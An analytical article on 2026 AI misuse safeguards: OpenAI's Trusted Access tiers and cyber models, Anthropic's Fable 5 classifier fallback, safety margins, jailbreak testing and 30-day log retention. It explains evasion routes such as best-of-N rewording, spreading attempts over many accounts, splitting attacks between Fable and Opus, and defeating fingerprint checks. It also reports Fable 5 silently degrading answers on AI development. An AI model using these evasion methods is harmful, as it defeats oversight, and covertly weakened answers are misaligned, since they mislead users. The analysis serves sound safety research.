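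False positives continued after the first weeks. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected complaints that users had filed up to April. One came from a competitor in a machine-learning contest, and another from a programmer reworking the interface of a video downloader that used the programmer's own cookies (small files that keep a browser logged in). Attackers steal such cookies, which may explain the flag. These complaints show what kinds of mistakes the system made, but not how often it made them.

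### Joining Trusted Access

Individuals could apply for access by verifying their identity on a ChatGPT web page. Companies could ask their OpenAI representative to give a whole team access. Researchers who needed models more permissive or more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex could express interest in OpenAI's invitation-only tier.

Verified users could continue high-risk dual-use work, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, taking malware apart and studying how attackers avoid detection. OpenAI continued to monitor verified users, and those who often asked for harmful actions could lose their access.

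By June 2026, OpenAI had set out stricter rules for organisations. An applicant might have to describe its security work and say which workspace it would use, and OpenAI reviewed each request. OpenAI told approved organisations to keep a separate workspace for internal security work. They could give access only to their own staff, and could not resell it, build it into a product or let customers use it. A penetration-testing firm, for example, could use the model to examine a client's network if the client had explicitly authorised this, but could not give the client access to the model.

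OpenAI doesn't explain why it bans firms from passing access along, but the likely reason is that it has vetted the firms and not their customers. The ban excludes businesses that buy security as a product and have no specialists of their own to put forward for vetting. They benefit only indirectly, when their suppliers do better work.

OpenAI's list of remaining risks includes mistakes by the company that does the identity checks, but verification still gives an attacker something to lose.

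### The user behind the customer

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that uses an OpenAI model through the API. OpenAI sees one customer, although the requests come from thousands of people. If one of them is an attacker, suspending the customer's account cuts off all the others.

OpenAI's remedy is a safety identifier, a label that the customer attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI announced it in February as part of its plans for GPT-5.3-Codex on the API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives the rules as they stood in November 2026, by which time they also covered later models such as GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw the model, and further requests return an error. If the customer sends no identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. If it does, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned,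 after warnings and a review by a person. A suspension lasts seven days unless the customer appeals successfully.

For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI has an additional check that can stop any single request that looks suspicious, even while the answer is arriving. OpenAI doesn't give the reason for this check, but with other customers it can let a doubtful request through and look at it again if more follow. ZDR customers are therefore probably interrupted more often.

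### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Verification had mainly changed how OpenAI's monitoring treated a user until April, when the company also changed the model. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Vaughan dates to 14 April, was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that it could also analyse compiled software, the form in which most programs reach users, without the source code. Defenders do this to inspect suspicious files, but it can also help attackers look for flaws in commercial products.

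Meanwhile, OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI first released to a small group of security companies, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI also warned that permissive models might come with limits where it could not see how people used them, particularly under zero data retention (ZDR) and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. The warning makes sense, because when a model refuses fewer requests, preventing misuse depends more on monitoring. But organisations with the most sensitive systems are likely to be the least willing to let an outside company store descriptions of their weaknesses. Some of the defenders who would gain most from a permissive model may therefore be unable to accept its terms.

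On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites:

| Level | Intended work | What happens in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by default | General work and programming | A classifier blocks a request for an exploit, or the model offers a way to detect the flaw instead |
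| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Reviewing code, analysing malware and testing repairs | The model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but won't attack a live address |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and similar specialist work | The model builds a tool to attack the live address and tries it out on the test server |

GPT-5.5-Cyber treated the request to attack a live address as legitimate, although it contained no evidence that the user had permission. The safeguard therefore had to come from OpenAI's approval of the customer and their agreement about what the customer may test. This makes a stolen account more dangerous. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone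 into giving away a password.

OpenAI said the preview was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not significantly more capable, and recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defenders. This made the restriction easier to justify, because people outside the top tier weren't missing a much stronger model. That may have changed by 23 June, when the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *尴尬了，OpenAI刚派GPT-5.5-Cyber修补地球，Codex却爆出致命bug* (2026) that the full version scored 39.5% on a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Part of that difference could come from fewer refusals. If the rest reflects greater skill, OpenAI was by then also reserving some of its best capability for the top tier, and admitting the wrong person would do more damage.

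### Open applications and a chosen list

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and made it available to organisations it had chosen itself, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. This went further than OpenAI's approach, which was to let people apply and then decide whether to accept them.

The choice is consistent with Anthropic's October 2024 plan to vet partners. When the list of organisations is short, a developer can examine each one closely and agree terms with it. There are also fewer accounts to steal, and fewer to investigate if something goes wrong. The developer can start with the companies whose software the most people depend on, so that one repair protects millions of users.

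The objection to such a list is that the developer will mostly think of organisations it already knows. It may overlook the volunteers who maintain many small pieces of software on which larger products depend, and an attacker needs only one piece that nobody has checked. A list also gives the developer power over the organisations on it, a problem the Stanford report raised about early testers.

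OpenAI preferred to take applications because it wanted legitimate defenders of every size to be able to qualify under objective criteria, including strong identity checks, Help Net Security reported. It also argued that attackers were already getting more out of existing models by using more computing power for each task, so safeguards could not wait until a future model crossed some threshold. If that's right, withholding one exceptional model does little about the attacks that older models already make possible. The weakness of taking applications is that OpenAI has to judge thousands of strangers, and even with a very low error rate it would admit a few attackers.

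At the top tier, OpenAI chose its users almost as selectively as Anthropic did. Its criteria also left room for judgement in practice. By June, they included how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a criterion that favours large or well-known organisations. Customers could not get GPT-5.5-Cyber through a contract or purchase alone.

The designs differed much more in what they offered everyone else. A small company that OpenAI turned down for GPT-5.5-Cyber could still use GPT-5.5, whereas a company that Anthropic left off its list could not use Mythos Preview at all. The company OpenAI turned down could also apply for Trusted Access to make GPT-5.5 more useful. Anthropic's restriction protected more strongly against misuse, but it also denied the model to every defender outside the list.

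## June 2026: Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after limiting Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, to chosen organisations. Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, belong to the Mythos class, Anthropic's tier above Opus. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million tokens of output. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the launch announcement that the two models have different names because they have different safeguards.

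Axios pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. The company says the safeguards had since improved enough. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to the Project Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview. Its developer page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, told everyone else that Fable 5 "offers the same capabilities", which is true only when no classifier triggers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, says that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when they do, because Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next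 most capable model, answers instead.

### What the classifiers look for

At launch, Fable 5 passed requests on three subjects to Opus 4.8. The first was cybersecurity. Mythos-class models can carry out several stages of an attack on their own, including scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic therefore designed the classifiers to catch offensive work in general as well as exploits.

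The second subject was biology and chemistry. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. For the time being, it blocked almost everything in biology. The third subject was distillation, in which a developer trains a competing model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and feared that the copies would lack safeguards.

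One sign of distillation is a prompt that tries to make the model write out its internal reasoning, but ordinary software often sends similar prompts. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that the classifier can react to a prompt that asks for a "reasoning" field in the output or gives the model a scratchpad to fill in. It recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

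### What happens to a flagged request

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers flagged requests automatically, with a notice and a label. Constellation Research thought the notice would not satisfy everyone but made the switch more transparent. Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it for Fable 5 or send it to a weaker model.

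On the API, Opus answers in Fable 5's place only if the developer has set this up. When a classifier stops Fable 5, the API returns the same kind of success response as it does for a finished answer. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that one field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and another usually names the subject, such as "cyber" or "bio". A program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal and may continue with an empty answer.

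The developer can name Opus 4.8 in the request and let Anthropic's servers retry the request on that model. In June this worked on Anthropic's own API and on its platform on Amazon Web Services, but not on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Customers of those services had to retry from their own software, and Anthropic supplied an add-on for this in some programming languages. No setting turned on the fallback for a whole account. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warned developers to add the fallback to every request their software could send. The code behind a retry button, for example, often builds its own request and may leave the fallback out.

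After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's servers record which model answered and, for about an hour, can send later requests straight to it, which avoids another attempt on Fable 5 that would probably fail. To do this, the servers store a fingerprint computed from the conversation, but not its text.

A classifier can also flag an answer while Fable 5 is still writing it. If the answer is being streamed, the user keeps the text written so far and Opus continues from there. If the software is waiting for the complete answer, the API discards Fable 5's text and Opus starts again. If Opus is overloaded or the customer has reached its Opus usage limit, the software receives the refusal instead, so a company that expects many flags needs spare Opus capacity.

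### Who pays

In June, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that a classifier stopped before Fable 5 had written anything. If the classifier stopped Fable 5 partway through an answer, the customer paid for the input and the text already written. Anthropic charged separately for the answer from Opus, at Opus prices. These were half of Fable's, according to WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Fable 5 Just Shipped* (2026).

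The guide by Bricken and colleagues includes a sample response in which Fable 5 reads 408 tokens and writes none, after which Opus 4.8 reads 412 and writes 264. At $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output, the customer pays only for Opus:

412 × $5/1,000,000 + 264 × $25/1,000,000 ≈ $0.009

An answer of the same length from Fable 5 would have cost about $0.017.

In long conversations, the cost depends on caching. A customer can have the processed form of a conversation stored so that the model doesn't have to process all of it again at every turn. Reading from this cache costs 10% of the normal input price, but writing to it costs 125% if the cache lasts five minutes and 200% if it lasts an hour. As Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains, each model has its own cache, so a switch to Opus would normally mean paying to write the whole conversation again. The credit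 refunds that extra cost. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, a length chosen for illustration, the guide's percentages give:

| How Anthropic charges for the conversation on Opus 4.8 | Share of normal input price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 100% | $0.50 |
| Writing to a five-minute cache | 125% | $0.63 |
| Writing to a one-hour cache | 200% | $1.00 |
| With the fallback credit | 10% | $0.05 |

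The credit thus saves about 58 to 95 cents on a single switch. Developers who build their own retry have to claim the credit within five minutes and resend the prompt unchanged.

By September, Anthropic was charging for some requests that it blocked before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It applied to requests involving biology, extracting the model's reasoning and building advanced AI, where the company measured few false positives. Blocked cybersecurity requests remained free, which suggests that the cyber classifiers were still flagging many harmless requests.

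The charge is a weak deterrent against short prompts. At Fable's input price, a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so 10,000 failures cost $100. But if a biologist's conversation of 100,000 uncached tokens is wrongly flagged, the blocked attempt costs $1, and the biologist also pays for the Opus answer.

### The safety margin

Anthropic expected many false positives because it chose to block some harmless requests. In its explanation of the cyber classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests by how dangerous they look. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

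The margin allows for classifier errors, which can make a harmful request look milder than it is. It also keeps weak jailbreaks from getting harmful requests through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and that requests are harmful from 70 upwards. An attacker finds a wording that lowers every score by 20. If the system blocks requests scoring 70 or more, harmful requests that would normally score 70 to 89 now get through. If it blocks from 40, the same wording lets through only requests that would normally score up to 59, which are all harmless. To get a harmful request through, the attacker would have to lower its score by more than 30 points.

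Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It accepted more false positives so that it could make the rest of the model widely available. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards in biology would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The choice seems reasonable for the many users who never touch these subjects. Biologists and security staff benefited much less, since on their own work they mostly got a model they already had.

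The margin also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic decides where harmful requests begin, so it can say a successful bypass only reached the margin. It said this about a bypass reported in June, but still responded by training a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Tests of the cyber classifiers

Before the launch, Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers on and the fallback off. The model made no progress on any of them, but the tests included no attempt to evade the safeguards. An outside partner then sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, which are the ones a developer is most likely to have prepared for.

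Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and reported that they found no universal one in over 1,000 hours. This makes it unlikely that one is easy to find. If skilled testers found one every 100 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be less than one in 20,000. But the chance would be about 5% if they found one every 330 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, and 37% if they found one every 1,000 hours. These calculations assume that discoveries come at random and that the testers were as capable as real attackers.

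Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. It said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could start again whenever the system blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than earlier public models did. Anthropic said that the tasks were mostly simple, and that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

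### What a session average hides

Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to what any particular user can expect, because the flags depend on the subject.

For example, suppose 100 users each have ten sessions. Four of them are biologists, and Fable 5 falls back in eight of every ten of their sessions. The other 96 users have eight interrupted sessions between them. That makes 40 interrupted sessions out of 1,000, or 4%, which fits Anthropic's figure. Yet the biologists lose Fable 5 in 80% of their sessions and everyone else in less than 1%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's own advice also suggests that fallbacks are concentrated among certain users. It warns of high fallback rates in security work and does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

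An average over sessions also treats a short chat and a long job alike. Anthropic promotes Fable 5 for long jobs, in which a program known as an agent may call the model hundreds of times. If each call has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance that a job of 200 calls meets at least one is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

At 0.5% per call, 63% of jobs would be interrupted. The calculation assumes that calls are independent, which they aren't. One alarming file can trigger flags repeatedly, while a job on a safe subject may never trigger any. With the same average per call, fewer than 18% of jobs would then be interrupted, but each of those would be interrupted more often.

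The effect of an interruption depends on the software. If an agent has helpers working on parts of the job, only the helper that triggered the flag moves to Opus and the others stay on Fable 5, so the quality of the finished work may vary from part to part. A developer who hasn't set up the fallback gets a refusal in the middle of the job instead.

### Degraded answers on building AI

Fable 5 had a fourth restriction at launch, this one applied without telling the user. It gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from the original 319-page system card. Its examples were the design of AI chips, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and pretraining pipelines, which handle the first and largest stage of a model's training.

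The passage mentions three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could add a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction as it generates text. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of the model's parameters to change its behaviour. Anthropic expected the intervention to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would be affected.

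Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude could speed up AI development as a whole, and in particular help other developers build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. The company argued that a technical restriction was needed because the developers most willing to break the terms would otherwise benefit most.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but users couldn't tell when it affected them. This is a serious defect in a research tool. An engineer who gets a poor answer about a training system may conclude that their idea was bad, or build on the answer. With the visible fallback, the engineer knows that a weaker model has answered and can look elsewhere for an answer. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

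Secrecy can improve security, because an attacker who gets no notice can't tell at once that a wording has failed and so finds it harder to improve the next attempt. But a user who doesn't know about a false positive can't report it, so the developer loses one of its main ways of finding mistakes. The security argument is also weaker here than it would be for weapons, since Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development were.

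After an outcry among researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison reports that the company told WIRED it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to the list of changes in the revised system card, dated 11 June, a flagged request about frontier AI development now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. The developer guide of 9 June lists three kinds of block, and the later June documentation adds a fourth, for work on competing AI models. The restriction stayed in place, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

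### Fallback compared with refusal

For a harmless request, a visible fallback is clearly better than a refusal. A student who asks Fable 5 how a vaccine works gets a good answer from Opus 4.8 and may lose nothing. A researcher with a week-long project loses more, because Fable's advantage over Opus grows with a task's length and complexity. The fallback also made the wide safety margin easier to accept, because refusing every flagged request would have left the flagship model unable to discuss almost all of biology, including routine topics such as blood tests.

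A malicious user also gets an answer, provided that Opus's own safeguards let the request through. But anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, so in most cases the fallback only saves the attacker from having to copy the prompt over. The fallback's safety therefore depends on whether Opus was safe to release and whether it is much weaker than Fable on the subject of the request. The evidence for such a gap is better here than it was for OpenAI's rerouting to GPT-5.2. The system card reports that Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as exploit development, and that Fable 5, with its classifiers and the fallback, did about as well as Opus.

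An attacker might still gain by combining the two models. When a classifier fires halfway through an answer, Opus 4.8 can continue the text that Fable 5 began. Bricken and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 doesn't normally let a user supply the start of its answer. If Fable 5's text contains a good plan, Opus may get further than it would have alone. An attacker could also have Fable 5 organise a large job and leave the flagged parts to Opus, since when one agent falls back to Opus, the others stay on Fable 5.

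Both methods work only if Fable's classifiers miss the dangerous content in the plan. Plain refusals would not prevent the second method, because the attacker could pass the flagged parts to Opus by hand. The system card's comparison suggests that the two models together do little better than Opus alone on standard cybersecurity tests, but a person who deliberately divides the work between them might do better than those tests indicate.

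### Fewer fallbacks in biology

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of allowed and forbidden content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it used the list to make new training data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a careful bet.

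Most of the benefit went to everyday users. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, explain biology to students and give doctors more help with clinical work. It still handed dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so the advice against using it for professional research remained. Legitimate research can include steps that would look alarming on their own, and better wording in the constitution can't fully solve that problem. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines similarly have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic planned to give such researchers access by verifying who they are.

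The fallback model for flagged biology requests also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, a newer and more capable model. Flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. The change gave biologists, and any malicious users, a more capable substitute for Fable 5. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk.

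### Switching on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Opus 5, which served as a fallback, had its own classifiers and could also hand exchanges to another model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 handed cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 did. Opus 5 used the two-step check that Anthropic had tested on weapons questions the previous winter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users could still scan source code for vulnerabilities. Writing exploits, testing a system by attacking it, and looking for flaws in compiled programs could trigger the switch.

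Opus 5.5, which followed in September, was more capable in biology and had classifiers similar to Fable's. By autumn, the result for each subject depended on the model:

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
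| Extraction of reasoning | No recommended fallback on the API | Blocked | Blocked |

Even with "no switch", Opus 5 did not answer everything, since it kept biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. A weaker model is less useful as a substitute when a user tries to extract a model's reasoning, because the user wants the reasoning of that particular model and another model can't supply it.

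By November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smaller and cheaper lines, also had classifiers that could decline requests. Developers no longer had to keep track of the best substitute for each case. They still had to ask for a fallback in every request, but they could set it to "default", and for most of these models the API would choose a substitute based on the subject of the request.

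### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September, produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of the improvement comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though it still may not develop exploits for them. In June, Anthropic had used finding vulnerabilities as its example of an ambiguous request that the classifiers were supposed to block. Allowing such requests gives defenders help they badly wanted, but it gives attackers the same help. A classifier that got better at telling the two groups apart would reduce false positives without also helping attackers. The 60% figure combines the effects of the rule change and better classification, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone.

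Anthropic later added Fable 5.2, which subscribers can choose alongside 5.1 and 5, according to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*. There seems to be no public fallback rate for Fable 5.2.

The figures for the earlier changes are reductions, so they can't be compared directly with the launch figure of under 5% of sessions. From a hypothetical launch rate of 4%, the August change would have lowered the rate to about 2.3% if biology caused half of the interrupted sessions, or to about 3.7% if biology caused a tenth of them.

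## June 2026: thirty-day retention becomes a condition of use

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping the prompts and outputs of every Covered Model for 30 days, on every platform that offers the model. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up wherever they wanted to use a Covered Model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the first two Covered Models, and Anthropic added version 5.1 of each on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November.

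Most customers would have noticed no difference. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans and from the chat app it sells to businesses. For programmers who used the API without zero data retention (ZDR), 30 days went from being the maximum retention period to the minimum. Older Claude models kept their existing terms, including ZDR.

Only organisations that had negotiated ZDR lost anything under the new rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned them that the rule overrode their agreements and that they could not opt out. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by the lawyer Lutkus in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026), Fable 5 was either missing from the menu for these organisations or greyed out, and the server rejected any request for it.

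Thirty days was an ordinary retention period, but Anthropic's rule was stricter than OpenAI's or Google Cloud's because it covered all traffic and, at first, had no exemption. OpenAI's window for abuse monitoring was also 30 days, according to the website Stealth Cloud, but OpenAI still generally accepted zero data retention (ZDR) customers and relied on checking their requests one at a time. For most of its own models, Google Cloud stores prompts only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity. It may then keep them for up to 90 days, though customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

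By autumn, Google was applying similar terms to other developers' models. It logged all traffic to several OpenAI models on its platform, including GPT Astra, and kept the logs for up to 30 days. Some developers let approved projects opt out.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic's argument for the rule starts with best-of-N jailbreaking, the repeated rewording of one forbidden prompt. Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is:

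1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

A system that checks each request and then deletes it will block about 497 of the 500 requests but never connect them. A stored record shows hundreds of near-identical blocked prompts from one account, which is hard to explain innocently.

The benefit of keeping logs depends on how soon someone acts on them. If one try in 200 succeeds, a developer that stops the account after 50 tries cuts the attacker's chance of success to 22%. But a script can send 500 requests in minutes, and an overnight scan would find them only after the attack had probably succeeded. The developer could still ban the account and train its classifiers on the wording that worked. These steps help more when the attacker needs many answers. At the same success rate, collecting 20 answers takes about 4,000 requests, unless a wording that works once also works on other questions.

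The attacker can also spread the tries over several accounts. With 50 accounts and ten tries each, the overall chance of success is still 92%, but each account has only about ten blocked requests. A virologist or a security tester might accumulate that many in ordinary work, so the attack is conspicuous only to someone who can compare the accounts.

A campaign made up of different tasks is harder still to recognize. One account might ask for a list of a company's suppliers, another for a copy of a login page and a third for a program that sorts passwords. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, argues that the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts in this way.

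The same post also mentions stolen credentials, such as the key a company's software uses to log in to the API. If an accounting firm's key has only ever been used for spreadsheets and is suddenly used to scan networks, someone has probably stolen it. To notice the change, Anthropic needs some record of how the firm normally uses the key. Theft also harms customers, so they have their own reason to want monitoring.

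Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. It does not say how many cases it found through stored data, or how many it would have missed without that data. The argument for retention is plausible, but the post does not measure how much protection retention adds.

### Counters, fingerprints and summaries

Anthropic could track a series of requests without keeping full logs, by counting how often its classifiers block something and deleting the text. In the example above, a limit of 20 blocks a day would cut the single-account attacker's chance from 92% to about 10%. Anthropic could also detect some stolen keys from records of when an account is active and how much it sends, again without keeping the text.

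A counter can't distinguish an attacker from a virologist, though, and it fails when the attempts are spread across 50 accounts. Fingerprints of the prompts could help with the second problem. Google may process traffic to the restricted cyber version of its Gemini 4 Argon model into what it calls "anonymized shingles". A shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words, which software can convert into a number. Two 20-word prompts that differ by one word in the middle share 15 of their 18 three-word shingles, so a computer can match them across accounts without the original text. Rewording or translating the prompt defeats the comparison. Google may also log this model's full prompts and responses, so its practice doesn't show that shingles alone are enough.

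Summaries of sessions would still be useful if users reworded their requests. An automated system could reduce each session to a line such as "asked for a copy of a bank's login page", store the line for a few weeks and look for sessions that fit together. Anthropic already has a tool called Clio that turns conversations into general patterns without giving staff access to the originals. Clio is designed to leave out anything about individuals or small groups of customers, so it could reveal a new kind of misuse but not who was responsible. A version that kept track of accounts could help identify them, but it would also store confidential information, because "drafting a takeover bid for a competitor" is sensitive even as a summary.

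Unlike any of these, full text lets the developer search past exchanges again. A successful jailbreak is by definition one the classifier missed, so a counter doesn't record it, and a summary may omit the detail that made it dangerous. If Anthropic learns of a new technique three weeks later, it can search the logs for earlier uses and find the people who benefited. Reviewers can also read a flagged exchange and clear the user. Forrester lists reducing false positives among the rule's purposes.

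Best-of-N jailbreaking, Anthropic's most specific example, is therefore a fairly weak argument for full logs, since counters and fingerprints would catch most crude versions of it. The case for full logs is stronger for new attacks and for campaigns split into harmless-looking tasks, but that doesn't mean every customer's text has to be available. In September, Anthropic began offering eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models until it finished Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the logs themselves. It evidently thought it could do without some organisations' logs for a time.

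Anthropic also doesn't explain on its help pages why the period is 30 days. A week of logs would be enough to cover the repeated prompts but not a slow espionage campaign, which might also last longer than 30 days.

### Who can read the stored data

By default, automated systems scan the logs and no Anthropic employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example when the automated systems flag it for potential harm. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. According to Lutkus, the reviewers' tools under the June rules also prevented them from exporting or downloading conversations.

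Anthropic gives flagging only as an example of what can lead to human review, so there may be other grounds. Anthropic also wrote that it had "instituted" logging of human access, which made Lutkus wonder whether it had tracked such access before.

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A commenter in lebovic's Hacker News discussion, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, objected that the launch announcement's promise of deletion in "almost all cases" lets the company keep data indefinitely. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* gives a limit of two years for flagged content. That is still about 24 times the normal period, and it can apply to harmless conversations flagged by mistake.

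Eligible organisations can manage the encryption keys for the stored data and get audit logs that show when Anthropic has accessed it. A customer that manages its own keys can cut off access by withdrawing them. The keys can't hide the contents from Anthropic's monitoring while it runs, because a scanner of this kind has to read the text. Anthropic also says it won't use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

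### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider they already trust. Amazon Bedrock had guaranteed that Anthropic never saw its customers' data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) says this guarantee got Bedrock through many companies' legal and security reviews. When Fable 5 launched, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary once they opted in.

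Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis wrote that without the guarantee, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He also criticized AWS for introducing the setting at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. Administrators could block data sharing across a whole company, but AWS had mentioned this only in its documentation. AWS also logged changes to the new setting under a different heading in its activity records, where existing alarms could miss them.

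However, no customer data left AWS by default. AWS's *Data retention* explained in June that Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the customer chose the sharing mode, and that choosing it did not share traffic sent to models that didn't require sharing. If a classifier stopped Fable 5 and the customer used the fallback credit on Opus 4.8, Anthropic could see the blocked request, but AWS did not share the weaker model's answer. This protected customers but left Anthropic's record incomplete.

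AWS later changed the arrangement. By 1 September, when a developer tried it for Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS had a mode in which its own staff did the reviewing. The terms in AWS's *Data retention* for November differ from those of June in almost everything except the period:

| Fable models on Amazon Bedrock | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
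| Data shared with Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Human review by | Anthropic | AWS |
| Retention period | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| ZDR | Case by case, with Anthropic's involvement | For customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |

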